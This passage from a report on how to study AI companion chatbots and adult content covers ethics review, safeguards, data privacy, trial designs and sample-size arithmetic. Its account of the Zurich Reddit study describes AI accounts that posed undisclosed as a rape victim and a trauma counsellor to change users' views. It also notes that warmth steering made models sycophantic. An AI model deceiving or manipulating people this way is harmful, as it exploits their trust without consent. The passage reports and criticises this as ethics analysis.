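The volunteers were also unlikely to be typical. Donald Strassberg and Kristi Lowe found in 1995 that students willing to take part in sex research had more sexual experience, less sexual guilt and more positive attitudes to sex than those who declined. Zillmann and Bryant's study, from which many non-students withdrew, probably had a similar bias. Such studies therefore tend to miss the people who feel most ashamed of using pornography.

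This bias should matter less in a trial of adult mode, because the question is about adults who ask for the feature, not adults in general. But some people who want sexual conversations will not want to be studied. The company should report how many people declined and whether they differed from participants in age or chatbot use.

Minors are a harder case. The 1970 commission recommended restricting young people's access to pornography but not consenting adults', according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, yet its satiation study included nobody under 21. No ethics board would let researchers give erotica to fourteen-year-olds. Evidence about minors has to come from those who have already seen such material, and a good result in adults is not evidence that it is safe for children.

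Experimenters who showed people violent pornography relied on debriefing, explaining the study afterwards and correcting any false impressions. There is some evidence that this worked. In 1984 Neil Malamuth and James Check had students read sexual stories and then debriefed those whose stories depicted rape. In a later survey, the debriefed students were less likely to believe certain myths about rape than students who had read about consensual sex.

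Other research on debriefing is less encouraging. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and his colleagues, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were false, students given high scores rated their ability higher than students given low scores did. Debriefing would probably help even less with attachment to a chatbot, because attachment doesn't depend on a false belief, and a woman can miss her AI partner while knowing that he is software.

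### Experiments without consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to show them fewer positive or fewer negative posts from their friends. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, about one fewer per thousand words. When Facebook and Cornell University researchers published this in 2014 as evidence of emotional contagion, many users were furious that nobody had asked them. According to Swissinfo, Facebook said the experiment was important for testing how its news feed affected people emotionally, but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

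The effect was tiny, which is a partial defence of the study. But the researchers only counted words, so they could not tell whether any users were depressed or had become worse.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes comments on 1,061 posts. For some of these, a second AI system first read the user's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions to that system falsely claimed the users had consented.

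The AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first called the risks "minimal". According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the study had damaged the forum itself, because people there could no longer trust that they were arguing with a person. An ethics board that considers only the risk to each participant will miss that kind of harm.

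The university's ethics committee had warned the team in advance that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and obeying the platform's rules. The recommendations were not binding, and the team followed neither. When the forum's moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication. The team decided not to publish only after the moderators had made the experiment public.

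The Zurich team had a reason for secrecy, since paid volunteers who know they are being watched may not argue as they normally would. Researchers who study AI companions don't have that excuse, because their participants already know they are talking to an AI and few people could keep up an act for a year.

### Should product tests need approval?

Companies routinely run experiments on their users, often to find out which of two versions of a product people use more. These tests usually get no ethics review. The main US rules cover research that the federal government funds or supports, and they define research as work designed to produce general knowledge. A company that spends its own money to choose between two chatbot personalities meets neither condition. Cornell's ethics board did not review the Facebook experiment because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers had seen only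 the results.

Some ethicists think the outrage over such tests is misplaced. Facebook could have changed every user's feed without asking anyone, but it would have learned nothing about the effects. Michelle Meyer and her colleagues reported in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If companies need approval only when they measure the effects of what they do, they have a good reason not to measure them.

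This is a strong argument against banning product tests, but a weak one against reviewing them. A company that tests whether a clingier companion keeps people talking is looking for something that might make users dependent, and those users don't know that they could refuse. A sensible rule would exempt trivial tests, such as those of a button's colour, but require review of any test that could plausibly affect users' mood, attachment or sexual behaviour, whether or not the company means to publish the results. Launching a feature that could have these effects should require the same review, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by skipping the test.

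### Safeguards, from screening to goodbye

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that is a useful model. About 2,000 British adults had short conversations every weekday for four weeks with an AI that the researchers adjusted to be more or less eager for a relationship. The UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford ethics committee approved the study. Participants gave informed consent, and during every conversation they could press a "Report Harm" button to end the session and alert the researchers. They received educational material every week and, at the end, an explanation of the research and advice on relationships with AI.

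Participants used the button only for technical problems. This is encouraging, but a button works best when a chatbot suddenly says something vile. A man who is gradually losing interest in his friends may not feel harmed. The study also paid bonuses for completing each week, which could encourage people to continue when they would rather stop. Kirk and colleagues recognise that vulnerable users may respond differently from the study's general-population sample.

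A year of sexual conversation would need stronger safeguards, beginning with screening. Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers should ask about recent suicide attempts, psychosis and current crises. They should also check identity documents, since age-estimation software can mistake minors for adults. They could invite the people they exclude to answer the same surveys without being offered the chatbot. The answers would at least show how these people differ from participants and how they fare over the year.

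Researchers need a plan for emergencies. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about thoughts of self-harm, and it would be indefensible to collect the answers and leave them unread for a year. If 3% of 8,000 participants report such thoughts in each survey, clinicians will have to contact 240 people promptly each time. These calls may prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to measure, so the product could look safer in the trial than it will be for customers who get no calls. The researchers should report how many people in each group needed help, and the company should offer the same help after launch.

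An independent monitoring board should follow the results during the trial. It could include a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has had an AI companion. Only the board should see how the two groups compare, because the company or the researchers might be tempted to change the trial if they knew. The board also needs the power to stop the trial without the company's permission.

The board should agree in advance on what would make it stop the trial. If it compares the groups after one, three, six and twelve months and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance each time, it has about a 13% chance of a false alarm if the chatbot has no effect. Using a threshold of about 1.8% for each comparison keeps the overall risk near 5%. The board should investigate every suicide attempt immediately, without waiting for a statistically significant difference between the groups,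 and pause the trial if the chatbot may have contributed.

The last safeguard is a plan for ending access. In the UK trial, people became sadder about the end of their conversations mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI. The researchers let them say goodbye to it, but 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards.

Those participants had talked to an AI for five to ten minutes a day for a month. Losing a romantic companion after a year could be much worse, and some users of companion apps have grieved when a company changed or closed the product. If the trial finds no serious harm, the simplest solution is to let people keep their companions. If it does find harm, researchers should give several weeks' notice, reduce access gradually, offer counselling and check on participants for some months afterwards. Before the trial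 starts, the company should promise not to charge people to get their companions back, since otherwise it could profit from the attachment its study created.

### Keeping the conversations private

The logs of a trial like this would contain sexual fantasies, accounts of affairs and thoughts of suicide. A hacker could leak them, or a court could demand them, perhaps in a participant's divorce. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. American researchers can apply for a certificate of confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most legal demands, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the company's own copy of the conversations.

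The company can also go bankrupt, as Character.AI did in October 2026. It put its platform up for sale along with the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data also included IP addresses and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The first disclosed bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it.

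Forty-two attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They argued that state law barred the sale of this personal information and that the proposed deal did not limit how the buyer could use or resell it. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, explains that the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. Some users may have thought their chats were confidential. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

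Character.AI replied that this was not a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would keep the service running. Chats would move with the platform so that users could keep their characters and histories, but under-18s' accounts and data would not be transferred. A court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026. Many users would probably rather keep their companions than have everything deleted, but they would have to trust a new company with what they had confided to Character.AI.

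The risk scores should particularly worry researchers, because a study of dependence produces very similar ones. A file that labels named customers as lonely or emotionally dependent would be valuable to an advertiser or a blackmailer. It is safest to collect as little as possible and to store the most revealing material separately from people's names.

| What to collect | Where to analyse it | When to delete it |
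|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Nowhere; a university stores them separately | After the last follow-up |
| Questionnaire answers | At the university, under code numbers | Keep without names, so that others can check the results |
| Daily minutes of use | At the university, under code numbers | Keep without names |
| Text of conversations | On a secure server, using software | Once outsiders have checked the analysis, by a date given in the consent form |
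| Scores for themes such as dependence | At the university, under code numbers | The company deletes its copy as soon as the university has one |

Deleting the text quickly protects participants, but then no one can check whether the software classified their conversations correctly. A reasonable compromise is to ask some participants for separate permission to let trained readers examine a sample of their chats. Researchers should also explain that deleting the research copy does not delete the conversations in a participant's ordinary account.

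Other people appear in these logs too. A man may describe his wife's illness or her sexual problems to his AI companion, and she has not consented to the study. Researchers should remove such details from any passage they publish. If they survey her as well, neither partner should be able to find out what the other said.

### Can it be wrong not to do the research?

Millions of people already use AI companions, and some think this makes it unethical not to study the effects. Companies are in effect running an experiment on all their users, without a comparison group or a monitoring board. A careful trial would expose a few thousand informed adults to a risk that many others already take without knowing it. If companions cause harm, more people will be harmed each year that good evidence is lacking. If they help, unnecessary restrictions could deprive lonely people of that help.

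The case against a trial is that a company should not be able to create a risk and then cite it as a reason to experiment. The Zurich team also thought its question was too important to wait for permission. Researchers can learn a good deal from people who already have companions, without giving one to anybody new. A trial might also make a product look respectable before anyone knows whether it is safe.

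The argument for a duty to do research is strongest for companies that already sell AI companions, since they profit from users' exposure and hold much of the evidence. It is weaker for OpenAI's adult mode, which has not launched. OpenAI can avoid the risk by leaving the feature off, and has no obligation to find out whether erotica would be good for its customers. But if it still hopes to launch, it would be much better to start with a few thousand volunteers who know the risks than to release the feature to everyone at once.

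## Randomised experiments

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to romantic or sexual conversations with an AI. The closest is the five-week trial of 2024 mentioned earlier, which Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Its 89 chatbot users could choose from five kinds of social and emotional conversation, including trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. But the researchers repeatedly reminded them that staff could read everything they wrote, and most people don't start an intimate relationship under such monitoring.

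Other experiments have assigned participants to milder conditions, such as personal chats, friendlier chatbots and breaks from AI. Together, they have encountered most of the problems that a trial of adult mode would face, but they can't settle the argument over adult mode itself.

### Nine conditions and a misleading adjustment

The OpenAI and MIT experiment assigned its 981 participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of conversation (personal prompts, non-personal prompts or any topic the participant chose). Because every participant used a chatbot, the experiment can only compare ways of using one.

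In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users ended a four-week experiment less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. For the engaging voice, the difference in dependence was −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, these figures compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and daily use was a post-treatment variable because the assigned condition affected it. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16.

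Holding daily usage time constant makes the comparison unfair. Six minutes a day was about average in the engaging-voice group, but only the keener text users typed for that long. If needy people tend to chat for longer, the analysis compares ordinary voice users with unusually needy text users, so voice will seem to protect people even if it has no effect.

The adjustment also removes any harm that voice does by keeping people talking. To put that back, one can add the part of the effect that runs through time:

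effect of assignment = difference at equal use + (link between use and outcome × change in use)

Fang and colleagues reported that link as 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence. The table shows how the results change depending on whether those figures refer to one extra minute a day or three extra minutes a day.

| Engaging voice compared with text | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
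| Difference at equal daily use, as reported | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Difference as assigned, if the link is per minute | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Difference as assigned, if the link is per three minutes | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The benefit of voice shrinks in both cases and becomes a harm in one. This reconstruction is rough, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the unit. Voice users spent longer with the chatbot, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes, so adjusting for time spent was bound to make voice look better.

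In October 2025 the team revised the paper, and the new abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Dropping the adjustment would probably not fully explain this change. In March the team had also reported less dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones (−0.06). People assigned to personal conversations spent 0.9 minutes less per day with the chatbot, so dropping the adjustment would have made this difference larger. If nothing else in the analysis had changed, the result would probably still be significant.

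To learn the effects of longer use, a researcher should assign people different daily limits, such as ten minutes for one group and an hour for another. Some people will ignore the limits or stop well short of them, but the comparison between the groups will still be fair.

### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, instead assigned participants to chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that they added to a language model's internal calculations as it wrote. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the model warmer, chattier and more likely to claim feelings of its own, while a negative number made it cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more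 eager for a relationship as the number rose, and that its replies remained coherent.

A developer could more easily instruct the chatbot in writing to be friendly, but users can override such an instruction by asking for a different manner. Kirk's team simulated users who did this halfway through a conversation. Models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. This difference would matter a great deal in a year-long trial, since some participants with a cold chatbot would certainly ask it to be nicer. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so an effect of warmth in this experiment could partly be an effect of flattery.

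In the main four-week trial, the researchers divided the 2,028 participants among the five versions. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and completed another survey about a month later.

People liked the warm versions less as time went on, but became more attached to them. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. At the end, 44% of participants accepted an offer to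 say goodbye to the AI, and people were about twice as likely to accept after a month as after one conversation.

Most of these effects peaked at a setting of +0.5 and were weaker at +1, where the chatbot may have seemed overfamiliar. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.3. An experiment with only a neutral and a very warm chatbot would have missed the peak, which is a good reason to test several settings.

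For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed a sign of dependence, an increase of about four percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people. The sign was the pattern described earlier, wanting the chatbot more while enjoying it less, and changes of any size counted. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance in the direction they expected. The result is a reasonable early warning, but it does not mean that one user in 23 becomes clinically dependent.

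Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction. But both groups had a chatbot, so the result can't show whether talking to one at all does good or harm.

The topic of conversation did matter slightly. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended 0.06 SD worse off than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotions group missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed, because they did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, whereas the policy group did better. That is possible, although few people would have predicted that discussing British policy with an AI for a month would make anyone feel better. The explanation also relies on comparing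 two separate trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants clearly noticed it, but it did not make them like the chatbot more, and it shifted their view of the chatbot only about 3 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears companions that remember everything. Still, after twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, the AI had little to remember, and a companion with a year of conversations to draw on could affect people quite differently.

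### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that talking to a chatbot can make people less lonely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot, and the benefit was similar to that of talking to another person. The researchers also tested a chatbot instructed to be useless, which had no effect, and one that was helpful but not empathetic, which had a small effect. These comparisons make it unlikely that people felt better merely from taking part. The benefit also appeared when participants chatted every day for a week.

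People may well feel less lonely right after a pleasant conversation, but it doesn't follow that they will be less lonely a month later. Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student messaged a caring chatbot called Sam, messaged another new student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Chatting with Sam eased bad moods more than keeping a journal did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal.

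The human partner is an unusually good comparison because both groups were texting, and PsyPost reports that both exchanged eight to ten messages a day. But students could also meet a human partner in person, unlike Sam. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 SD, so it may have missed a small benefit from Sam. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for isolated older adults.

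Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared a companion chatbot with word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be their trial, in which 183 people did one or the other daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with people. But the researchers did not assign participants to see the chatbot as human, so this finding is no stronger as evidence of cause than a survey result. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This suggests that companion chatbots are not habit-forming for everyone who tries them, although the participants were not necessarily people who wanted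 a companion.

In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a random half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

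This is the most serious evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can do harm. The team preregistered the trial, included an untreated comparison group, and measured what people did as well as how they felt. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) also gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm, so the researchers were not committed to finding one of them. But they designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 SD, and with a sample large enough to do that, results can be consistent and statistically significant even when the change in people's lives is small.

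It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The treatment group had to spend part of every day for a month talking about their feelings and concerns, while the comparison group had no such task. Anyone who thinks about their problems every day might feel worse, whether they tell a chatbot or a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A third group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have been worth the money, because it would have shown how much of the rumination depended on the AI.

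Being told to confide in a chatbot may also affect people differently from choosing to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine conditions as the OpenAI and MIT experiment, and its title states its main conclusion. If that is right, the French result may make AI companions look worse than they are for people who seek them out. It could also make them look better than they are, if those people are the most likely to become dependent.

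| Trial | Length | Chatbot compared with | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes to one week | Unhelpful or less caring chatbots, among others | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | One-sentence journal | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Usual habits | Higher |

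The trials in this table differ in their comparisons as well as their length, so they don't support the conclusion that chatbots help over a week, have no effect over a fortnight and do harm over longer periods. The two middle trials were also far too small to detect an effect of the size the French team was looking for. A single trial that surveyed the same people after a day, a week, a month and a year would show whether the benefit turns into harm.

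### What a developer could assign

Access is the most natural thing to randomise for adult mode. When an adult asks for the feature and agrees to take part, a computer could randomly assign whether they get it now. The experiment would then study the people a launch would affect, which none of the trials above did.

People who ask for the feature and don't get it will be annoyed, and many will go elsewhere. Delayed access makes the refusal easier to accept, because the comparison group expects to get the feature in twelve months. It also suits companies, which often release features gradually anyway. The company should make its promise of access conditional on the trial finding no serious harm. Otherwise, it will have to give a harmful product to the people it had protected. The experiment ends when the comparison group gets the feature, so the delay has to be as long as the effects that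 the researchers want to study.

A company could instead give everyone adult mode and vary a feature of it, such as voice, memory or the chatbot's willingness to play a romantic partner. This could show how to make adult mode less harmful, though not whether it is harmful as a whole. Steering would let the company vary warmth in small steps. A developer can steer its own best model, whereas Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal workings they could access, and so used one much smaller than the leading models.

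When people already have a habit, researchers can assign a break from it. Zhao and colleagues did this with ChatGPT users, as others had done with Facebook. Their browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and they checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. A two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD more than a one-day break. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD.

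One weakness is that only 74.3% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the break, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. This may be because the researchers offered the two-week group $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. If the people missing from the one-day group were the ones whose loneliness had fallen most, the two-week break would look more effective than it was. But to produce the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than everybody else's, which is unlikely. Zhao's team also reweighted the data to account for the dropouts and got a similar result.

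The sample size is a bigger concern. The researchers planned for an effect of at least 0.3 SD but found one of 0.10 SD (p = 0.03). As with the centrefold experiment, the true effect is probably smaller. The trial is worth repeating with several thousand people, preferably including many who have AI companions.

### Encouragement and holdout groups

Researchers can't always control access to a product. A university, for example, can't stop anyone from using Replika. Researchers can still run an encouragement experiment, in which a random half of the participants receive a nudge, such as a free subscription or a daily reminder, to use something that everyone is free to use. The French trial worked this way, since participants chose their own AI tool and nobody could make them use it.

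Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups gives the effect on people whose behaviour the nudge changed. If the nudge raises the share of people with a companion from 10% to 40% and raises average loneliness by 0.03 SD, the effect on those people is 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or 0.1 SD. This calculation assumes that the nudge affects people only by getting them to use a companion. A daily message asking "Have you talked about your feelings today?" would probably break that assumption, because it could make people brood even if they never opened the app.

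An encouragement experiment can also only measure the effect on people who change how much they use the AI because of a reminder. This excludes the people who matter most to some critics, such as a man who talks to his AI girlfriend every night with or without a reminder. It excludes people who ignore the reminder because they find the idea absurd, too.

A holdout group is the best way to study effects over several years. When a company launches a feature, it keeps withholding the feature from a small random share of users. Companies already do this to measure a feature's effect on revenue, and they could survey the same groups to test whether it makes people lonelier. The holdout group can be small because the group with the feature is enormous. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, a company would need survey answers from only about 3,140 people without the feature, half as many as it would need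 in each of two equal groups.

The difficulty with a holdout study is getting users to answer the survey. If 2% of users respond, the company has to withhold the feature from 157,000 people to hear from 3,140. The kinds of people who respond may also differ between the groups, for example because satisfied users of adult mode want to defend it. It would be much better to recruit volunteers and survey them before launch, then choose at random who goes without the feature. Even so, a holdout study begins only once millions of others have the feature, so it is a good way to catch slow effects that an earlier trial missed but should not replace that trial.

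### What participants expect

As in the Facebook experiments, no placebo is possible, so participants' expectations may bias their answers. Someone who has waited for adult mode since 2025 may report feeling better simply because it has arrived.

Disappointment in the comparison group is a particular risk in a trial of access. Suppose adult mode does nothing, but being refused it lowers people's well-being by two points out of 100 for a few weeks. In a survey after one month, adult mode would appear to improve well-being by two points. By twelve months most people would presumably have got over the disappointment, which is another reason to make the twelve-month survey the main one.

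In the deactivation experiments, the comparison groups also took a short break. A developer could similarly give its comparison group a different new feature, unrelated to sex or companionship. Before assigning people to groups, the researchers should also ask them how they expect adult mode to affect them. If only those who expected harm report it, expectation is a likely explanation, but a finding of harm is much harder to dismiss if people who expected to benefit end up lonelier.

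This problem affects some outcomes less than others. It is easier for people to persuade themselves that they feel lonely than that they ate dinner alone four times last week, so the French trial's data on dinners is useful even though it was self-reported too. Phone records of calls and sleep would be even better.

Comparing versions of a chatbot largely avoids the difficulty, because a participant given one of five levels of warmth can't easily tell which level it is or what other participants are getting. A developer could therefore combine the two approaches by randomly assigning access, then randomly assigning a version to those who get it without telling them which.

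### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed per group is 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size in standard deviations (SD). Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, the largest that Kirk's results don't rule out for warmth and emotional health, requires 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,280 people per group.

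Surveying everyone before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. People who are lonely in January tend to be lonely in December, so the analysis can use the first survey to remove much of the variation in the final scores. If scores at the start and the end correlate at 0.7, this removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variation, and the trial needs only 51% as many people, or about 3,200 per group. Over a full year the correlation may be weaker. At 0.5, the trial needs 75% as many people, or about 4,700 per group.

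Non-compliance increases the required sample size further. Suppose that 75% of people offered adult mode use it, and that 15% of the comparison group find something equivalent on another app. The offer then raises use by 60 percentage points. If sexual conversation changes a user's well-being by 0.05 SD, the average difference between the groups will be only 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03 SD. The required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8, from 3,200 people per group to 8,900. If a fifth of participants drop out, the trial has to start with about 11,100 per group, or more than 22,000 in all.

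| Step | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| Use starting scores (correlation 0.7) | 3,200 |
| Allow for a 60-point shift in use | 8,900 |
| Allow for 20% dropping out | 11,100 |

The number of participants needed grows quickly as the gap in use between the two groups shrinks. In Kraut's failed experiment with free internet service, the gap was ten percentage points, so the study would have needed 100 times as many households as it would have with perfect compliance. A developer should therefore run a short pilot to see how many people take up the feature and how many in the comparison group use a similar one elsewhere. Excluding everyone who did not do as asked would not solve the problem, because it would undo the random assignment.

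Whether to apply the penalty depends on the question. The decision rule suggested earlier for adult mode concerned an average fall of two points on the WHO-5, or 0.1 SD, among everyone offered the feature. That average already includes people who never use it, so there is no need to multiply by 2.8. The trial needs about 1,570 people per group, or 800 with good baseline scores. With either sample size, it would also have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point fall if adult mode has no effect.

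The plan also called for comparing the share of people whose well-being falls by ten points or more. Distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 people per group, or 4,800 if a fifth drop out. A trial large enough to detect a difference in the average can therefore be far too small to detect that two more people in every hundred are doing badly.

Vulnerable people are even harder to study. If one participant in twenty has recently been bereaved, a trial with 800 people per group will include only 40 bereaved people in each. Studying them as precisely as everybody else would take 16,000 people per group. It is much cheaper to recruit several hundred bereaved people deliberately, randomise them separately from other participants, and give them the closer clinical attention that an ethics board would want anyway.

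## Natural experiments from product changes and age limits

A company that has never run a trial may still have produced good evidence by accident. When it releases a feature in one country before another, or suddenly withdraws one, some people's use changes for reasons unrelated to how lonely they were. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and the study of broadband and sex crime in Norway used one. A natural experiment can stand in for random assignment if the people it affected would otherwise have fared like the people it didn't affect. Researchers have to justify that assumption in each case because people weren't assigned at random.

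### A before-and-after comparison of two groups

Suppose an app launches romantic companions in the north of a country in January and in the south a year later. Researchers survey the same adults in both regions just before the first launch and again in December, using a well-being scale from 0 to 100.

| Average well-being | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (companions available) | 60 | 57 | −3 |
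| South (not yet available) | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 |

Well-being fell by three points in the north, but it also fell by one point in the south, where nobody had the app, perhaps because of a recession. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the south's change from the north's, which gives −3 − (−1), or −2. Looking only at the north would overstate the app's effect, and comparing the regions only in December would show no difference. The regions don't have to start at the same level, because any permanent difference between them cancels out.

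The method assumes that, without the app, well-being in the north would also have fallen by one point. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check earlier surveys. If the north had dropped from 63 to 60 in the previous year while the south went from 59 to 58, the north was already losing two points a year more than the south, and the app may have had no effect. Parallel trends in earlier years make the assumption more plausible, but a separate event in the month of the launch, such as a large factory closing, could still have lowered well-being in the north.

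Migration to rival apps can also bias the comparison. Suppose the companions do lower average well-being by two points, but some southerners read about them and start using similar ones on another app, which lowers the south's average by a further point, to 56. The estimated effect is then −3 − (−2), or −1, half the true harm. Researchers should therefore follow everyone they surveyed in January, including people who have left the app, and ask which other apps they use.

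### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges gradually until September 2006, when anyone could join. Students needed an email address from a college on the list, so when they got access depended largely on where they studied. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the launch dates at 775 colleges with a national student health survey that had run twice a year since 2000. They recovered most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest colleges.

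After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at the highest risk of mental illness.

Facebook launched first at more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. That difference alone doesn't bias the result, but a faster decline in mental health at those colleges could. The researchers found no sign of one in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they had enrolled in different years. Those with longer exposure had worse mental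 health.

A gradual rollout can make the standard calculation understate harm, because it sometimes compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the harm grows with time, students' mental health is still worsening at the comparison colleges, which hides some of the harm at the new ones. Braghieri and his colleagues repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons and still found harm. Anyone who studies a feature released in stages should also use methods that avoid them.

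The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers every student at a college. This is an advantage because the estimate includes effects on the roughly 15% of students without an account, which the deactivation experiments could not measure.

The result is about as convincing as evidence can be without random assignment, but it concerns a product that no longer exists. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that the site then had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing. The researchers also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. They assume the effect stayed the same for fifteen years, though the product changed almost completely, so this estimate deserves much less confidence than the main result.

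### Game consoles by lottery

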